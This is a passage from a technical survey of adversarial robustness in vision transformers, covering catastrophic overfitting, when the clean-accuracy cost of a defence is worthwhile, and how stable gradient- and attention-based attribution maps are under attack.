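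In catastrophic overfitting, a model learns to withstand single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Shao and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with a fast single-step method designed to avoid this, but accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, stayed close to zero. Testing with FGSM alone could miss this failure, because FGSM also takes a single step.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

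When a defence lowers clean accuracy, whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

Suppose a share q of inputs is under attack. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by C points and raises robust accuracy by R points, it reduces the total number of errors only when

q > C/(C + R)

The table applies this formula to results described earlier. For XCiT-S12, it assumes that the ordinary model scores zero under attack.

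| Defence, data and budget | Clean accuracy lost | AutoAttack accuracy gained | Share of attacked inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of XCiT-S12, ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.1 | 41.8 | 16% |
| JaSMin with ratio, k = 70, Imagenette, 2/255 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 24% |
| Elliptical attention, ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| JaSMin with log g₁, CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 59% |

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy the most but becomes worthwhile at the lowest rate of attack. The rows use different datasets and budgets, so small differences between them mean little. The formula weights all errors equally. If an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, a defence is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack than the formula gives.

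The loss of clean accuracy also varies with the architecture. In a preliminary experiment by Shao and colleagues, an adversarially trained ViT was about as robust as a large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, and had much higher clean accuracy. QUEST and PIDformer raised clean accuracy slightly, so the main uncertainty about them is whether their gains under attack are real.

### Stable explanations and stable answers

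Robustness can also refer to a model's explanations. An attribution map marks the parts of an input that supposedly led to the model's answer. Gradient-based maps show how strongly the answer responds to each pixel, while attention-based maps use the attention weights. An attacker may be able to change either kind of map without changing the answer, so a stable explanation and a robust prediction are different properties.

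Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training with a high learning rate makes gradient-based attribution maps more stable but often makes attention-based maps less stable. Their method uses rates just below the point where training breaks down. They used a tenth of that rate for the vision transformer's final classification layer to prevent instability.

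High learning rates steer training towards flatter solutions. For example, if the loss is ½hθ² for a single parameter θ, its curvature is h, and each training step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. Training settles only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 at a rate of 0.1 and 4 at a rate of 0.5. Under further assumptions, Mehrpanah and colleagues show that flatness with respect to the parameters also limits how fast the gradient changes with the input.

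The stability test searched for a small input change that turned the map as far as possible. If α is the angle between the old and new maps, the score is 2 sin(α/2), minus a very small penalty for changing the model's output. A score of 0 means the map kept its direction, and 1.41 means it turned 90 degrees. The table gives average scores for vision transformers trained from scratch on Imagenette. Attention rollout and attention flow are two ways of combining the attention maps of all layers.

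| Type of attention | Explanation | Ordinary learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Input gradient | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Softmax | Last attention map | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Softmax | Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Softmax | Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Without normalisation | Last attention map | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Without normalisation | Attention rollout | 0.29 | 0.17 |
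| Without normalisation | Attention flow | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The attack on attention-based maps took more and larger steps than the one on gradients, so only scores for the same kind of map are comparable. An explicit penalty on the input gradient lowered the gradient score to 0.08 but raised the rollout score to 0.30, a side effect similar to that of the high learning rate.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the difference using entropy, which measures how concentrated the attention weights are. A minimum entropy restricts how far an attention layer's weights can move. With two tokens and no minimum, the weights can change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. With a minimum of 0.67, the furthest they can move is roughly from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, a distance of 0.28. Uniform weights can't move at all without lowering the entropy.

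A high learning rate enlarges the query and key matrices, which lowers the minimum entropy and lets entropy vary over a wider range. In the experiment, average entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 153 patches instead of 192.

The argument limits only the largest possible change, not the change a small perturbation can cause. Highly concentrated attention can be very stable, as the earlier analysis of g₁ showed, so low entropy allows unstable maps but does not guarantee them.

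Mehrpanah and colleagues also replaced softmax with attention whose weights need not sum to one. With this change, the high learning rate made rollout maps more stable, which supports their view that normalisation matters. But the new layer is not clearly better, since its rollout score of 0.17 is worse than the 0.12 of the softmax model with an ordinary learning rate. The gains appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried. For maps that combine attention with gradients, the score worsened from 0.73 to 1.01.

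A stable attention map can also be uninformative. Adversarial training gave the softmax model a low rollout score of 0.10, but its average entropy was 5.27, which is the maximum to two decimal places. The map hardly changed under attack because it gave almost every patch the same weight.
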